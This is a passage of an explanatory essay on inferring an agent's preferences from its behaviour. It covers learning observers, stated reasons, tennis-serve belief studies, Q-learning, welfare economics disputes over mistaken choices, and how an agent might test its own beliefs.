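A change in the world can sometimes replace the experiment. Rawat and Rust report a proof that watching an agent in two environments reveals its rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The landslide was such a change, because it separated the two sets of rewards for the walker at the fork. But this works only if the walker knows about the landslide, since a walker who goes left may not have heard about it.

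### Agents that are still learning

People also correct their own beliefs as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer trying to infer what a learner wants. The learner acts, receives rewards and gradually does better, but the observer sees only the actions. For example, a film recommender may have to infer the tastes of someone who is still finding out that they like thrillers.

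The observer's inferences depend on how the learner learns. If the learner is "no-regret", its average loss compared with always acting optimally shrinks towards zero. The observer can match this performance by assuming that the learner's most recent action is the best one. In the simplest setting, where the situation never changes, if the learner's total loss after T steps is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T).

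No method can guarantee that an observer will recover all of a no-regret learner's rewards. The proof uses a learner who takes the same action every time. All the actions might be equally good, or this one might be worth 1 and the others 0. The learner behaves identically in both cases, so the observer's error can keep adding up at the same rate forever.

The other possibility is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses actions more often when they seem better but still sometimes chooses the others. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(k × estimated reward of a), where k measures how strongly the learner favours actions that seem better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's estimates approach the true rewards. An observer who knows k can then apply the earlier formula for choice frequencies to the whole record, dividing the logarithm by k to get the difference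 in reward between two actions.

Early mistakes matter less as the record grows. Suppose k is 1 and a learner splits its first 100 choices equally between two actions. It then discovers that one is better and chooses it three times as often as the other. The true difference in reward is log 3, or about 1.10. The observer's estimate would be about 0.97 after 1,000 choices in total and about 1.09 after 10,000.

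The table gives the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. "Guaranteed" means the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the learner improves fast enough.

| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often the learner would choose each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Guarantee impossible | Guaranteed |

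The conjectures are mainly about how fast the error shrinks. In the simplest setting, if every estimated reward is within a given distance of the true reward, the action with the highest estimate is worse than the best action by at most twice that distance.

A value translation must do more than identify the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that one may also want rewards that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment. Their positive results also depend on the learner receiving accurate feedback. A person who never tries the alternative gets no feedback on it, so their mistake can persist throughout the record.

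### Stated reasons

People can also explain their choices. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next. The woman explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would make her less nervous. Her explanation removes the apparent inconsistency and identifies a belief to check. If tea would have made her as nervous as coffee, only the second day's choice rested on an error.

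Relying on people's stated reasons assumes that they know their reasons and report them honestly. That is doubtful when they act from habit, or have several reasons and mention only the most respectable one. A citizen who values democracy both for its own sake and as a defence against corruption might talk only about corruption, because it is easier to argue about. An observer would then wrongly expect the preference to disappear once the citizen learned that democracy doesn't reduce corruption.

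A later correction can test a stated reason. If a traveller claims to visit spring A only because it heals, but keeps going there after learning and accepting the true odds, the stated reason was probably incomplete.

### Situations in which the preference is already known

In the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, assuming that servers want to win made it possible to infer their beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, examined ten pairings of elite players, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing. On each serve, the server aims to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body.

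Anderson and colleagues estimated the probability that each kind of serve would land in and lead to the server winning the point. They made one set of estimates from the results alone and a second that also required the server's choices to make sense for someone trying to win. They treated the second set as the server's beliefs. Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by choosing the best directions according to the first set, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. The researchers attribute such gaps to the servers' beliefs, not to their ability to choose well given those beliefs.

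Even though Anderson and colleagues knew the servers' goal, they had to assume how far ahead a server plans in order to infer the servers' beliefs. They tried three possibilities: the whole service game, the current point and the current serve. Nadal won about 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, his choices implied beliefs under which he would win only 64%. If he was planning for the point, they implied about 81%. The whole-game model fitted best for only one of the ten pairings, so an observer who assumed it would have mistaken short-sighted planning for pessimistic beliefs.

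Researchers also disagree about whether professional servers make these mistakes at all. If servers and receivers both play as well as possible, the server should be equally likely to win with serves in every direction. Gauriot, Page and Wooders found this pattern in nearly 500,000 serves. Anderson and colleagues got a different result, which they attribute mainly to modelling how each serve affects the rest of the game.

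*Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares college players' stated targets with their realized and optimal ones, again assuming that they want to win the point. Asking players about their targets is useful because a badly placed serve may come from poor execution instead of a false belief.

Machine-learning researchers have made similar attempts. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built false beliefs into their model of how a person plans, so that a poor choice need not count as evidence of an odd preference. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) learned a user's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then used them to infer goals in other tasks. This works only if the user has the same beliefs in both kinds of task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that learning how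 people make poor choices can improve inferences about rewards, but note that both assume how a person chooses doesn't change over time.

### Inspecting how the agent computes its choices

Suppose an observer can look inside the machine that chooses a spring. The machine stores 0.8 as the chance that A heals and 1 as the value of recovery, multiplies them, and compares the result with the one for B. A machine that stored 0.5 and 1.6 would make the same choice, but the observer can see that this one stores 0.8 and 1.

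The observer still has to know which number is the belief, and a programmer's labels may be wrong. Beck describes functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a preference because of its causal role, not its location or what it is made of. This suggests testing the numbers by giving the machine new evidence about the springs. The number that changes in response is probably the belief, and one that stays the same is more likely to be the value of recovery.

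Inspection won't help if the agent never stored the two separately. Rawat and Rust describe Q-learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect from each action. This estimate is called Q. When the machine takes action a in state s, it updates the estimate by

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + β × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

Here α controls how quickly the machine learns and β is the discount factor. The machine doesn't need a model of where its actions lead. An inspector might find 0.8 for going to A and 0.2 for going to B, but couldn't tell from these numbers how much of each reflects the odds and how much reflects the value of a cure. The rewards from the machine's training would be more informative.

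### The dispute over an inner rational agent

Welfare economists face this problem whenever they judge a policy by what people want, because people's choices are sometimes mistaken or inconsistent. Fumagalli describes a method the economists Bernheim and Rangel developed for such choices. It counts tea as better than coffee for someone who never chooses coffee when tea is available. If the person's choice varies with something irrelevant, such as menu order, the method leaves the ranking open unless some of the choices were mistakes.

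Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and would have chosen something else without the misunderstanding. If Sam overlooked a label on the bowl of wasabi, eating it was a mistake. Economists can set that choice aside and infer Sam's preferences from other meals.

The traveller's choice of spring A is harder to classify. It was a mistake if the traveller's guidebook already contained the evidence for the lower probability. If nobody had discovered that evidence yet, the choice wasn't a mistake by Bernheim's definition, because the traveller made reasonable use of the available information. An agent with a better world model needs a broader test, based on what it would have chosen with the information it has now.

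Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no general reason to think that there is a rational agent inside each person. Fumagalli presents their objection as a dilemma. If informed preferences are attitudes that people already have, there is no psychological evidence for them. If they are only attitudes that people would have under other conditions, they may be a poor guide to what is good for people as they are.

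Fumagalli replies that economists don't have to assume an inner agent. They can specify conditions, such as accurate information about the options and consistency between choices, and check which preferences meet them, without claiming that the person had those preferences all along. Bernheim himself thinks people often weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose.

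The light-bulb experiment supports this reply. Allcott and Taubinsky didn't have to guess what each participant would want without the error, because the participants made the second set of choices themselves. Their method assumes that the second choices are a better guide than the first, but this assumption rests on a fact about electricity costs.

Critics also argue that different reconstructions of a person's preferences can fit their choices equally well. For example, someone's saving decisions might suggest patience in one setting and impatience in another, and more information about interest rates might not show which attitude to respect. Fumagalli answers that economists can often rely on the consistent part of a person's choices and combine several kinds of evidence. If someone would pay between $3 and $5 for a mug, depending on how the seller presents it, economists can also use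 those figures as bounds on its value. But Bernheim concedes that his method may not settle much when inconsistent choices are widespread.

Fumagalli's defence is strongest for errors like the traveller's. Better information about the springs improves the chance of recovery, which the traveller wanted all along. The defence is less convincing when people's preferences remain inconsistent after they learn the facts, because accurate information then doesn't determine which preference to use.

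### What an agent can find out about itself

An agent that stores its beliefs and utilities separately can directly test whether a preference depends on a belief by rerunning an old decision with only that belief corrected. In the light-bulb experiment, the information might have affected people in other ways, and researchers can't make them forget it to check. An agent that has kept its old world model can restore the old belief and see whether the old choice returns. It can also ask which spring it would choose if each had an even chance of healing, without waiting for such a case to arise.

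The agent should test its beliefs in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose the traveller also wrongly believed there were bandits on the road to spring B, and subtracted 0.5 from the value of going there because of them.

| Beliefs corrected | Spring A | Spring B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | −0.3 | A |
| Odds of healing only | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| Bandits only | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
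| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |

The preference for A disappears only when both beliefs are corrected, so testing them separately would wrongly suggest that it didn't depend on an error. Ten doubtful beliefs have 1,024 possible combinations of corrections. A machine could run through these quickly, but researchers testing them on people would need a new group for almost every one.

These advantages disappear if the agent overwrites its old probabilities, because it can no longer restore them. Trying different probabilities also can't reveal an error that someone else built into the agent's utilities. The water-fetching machine would choose A whatever probabilities it tried, so it would need outside evidence, such as the programmer's notes, to discover the programmer's mistake.

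People can try the same test in their imagination, but they can't hold everything else fixed, because a false belief may have shaped the feelings they use to judge what they would have wanted without it. Any agent may also be tempted to accept the answer it likes, as the traveller was with the tiresome promise to the village. Keeping the old model and utilities would let someone else repeat the test.
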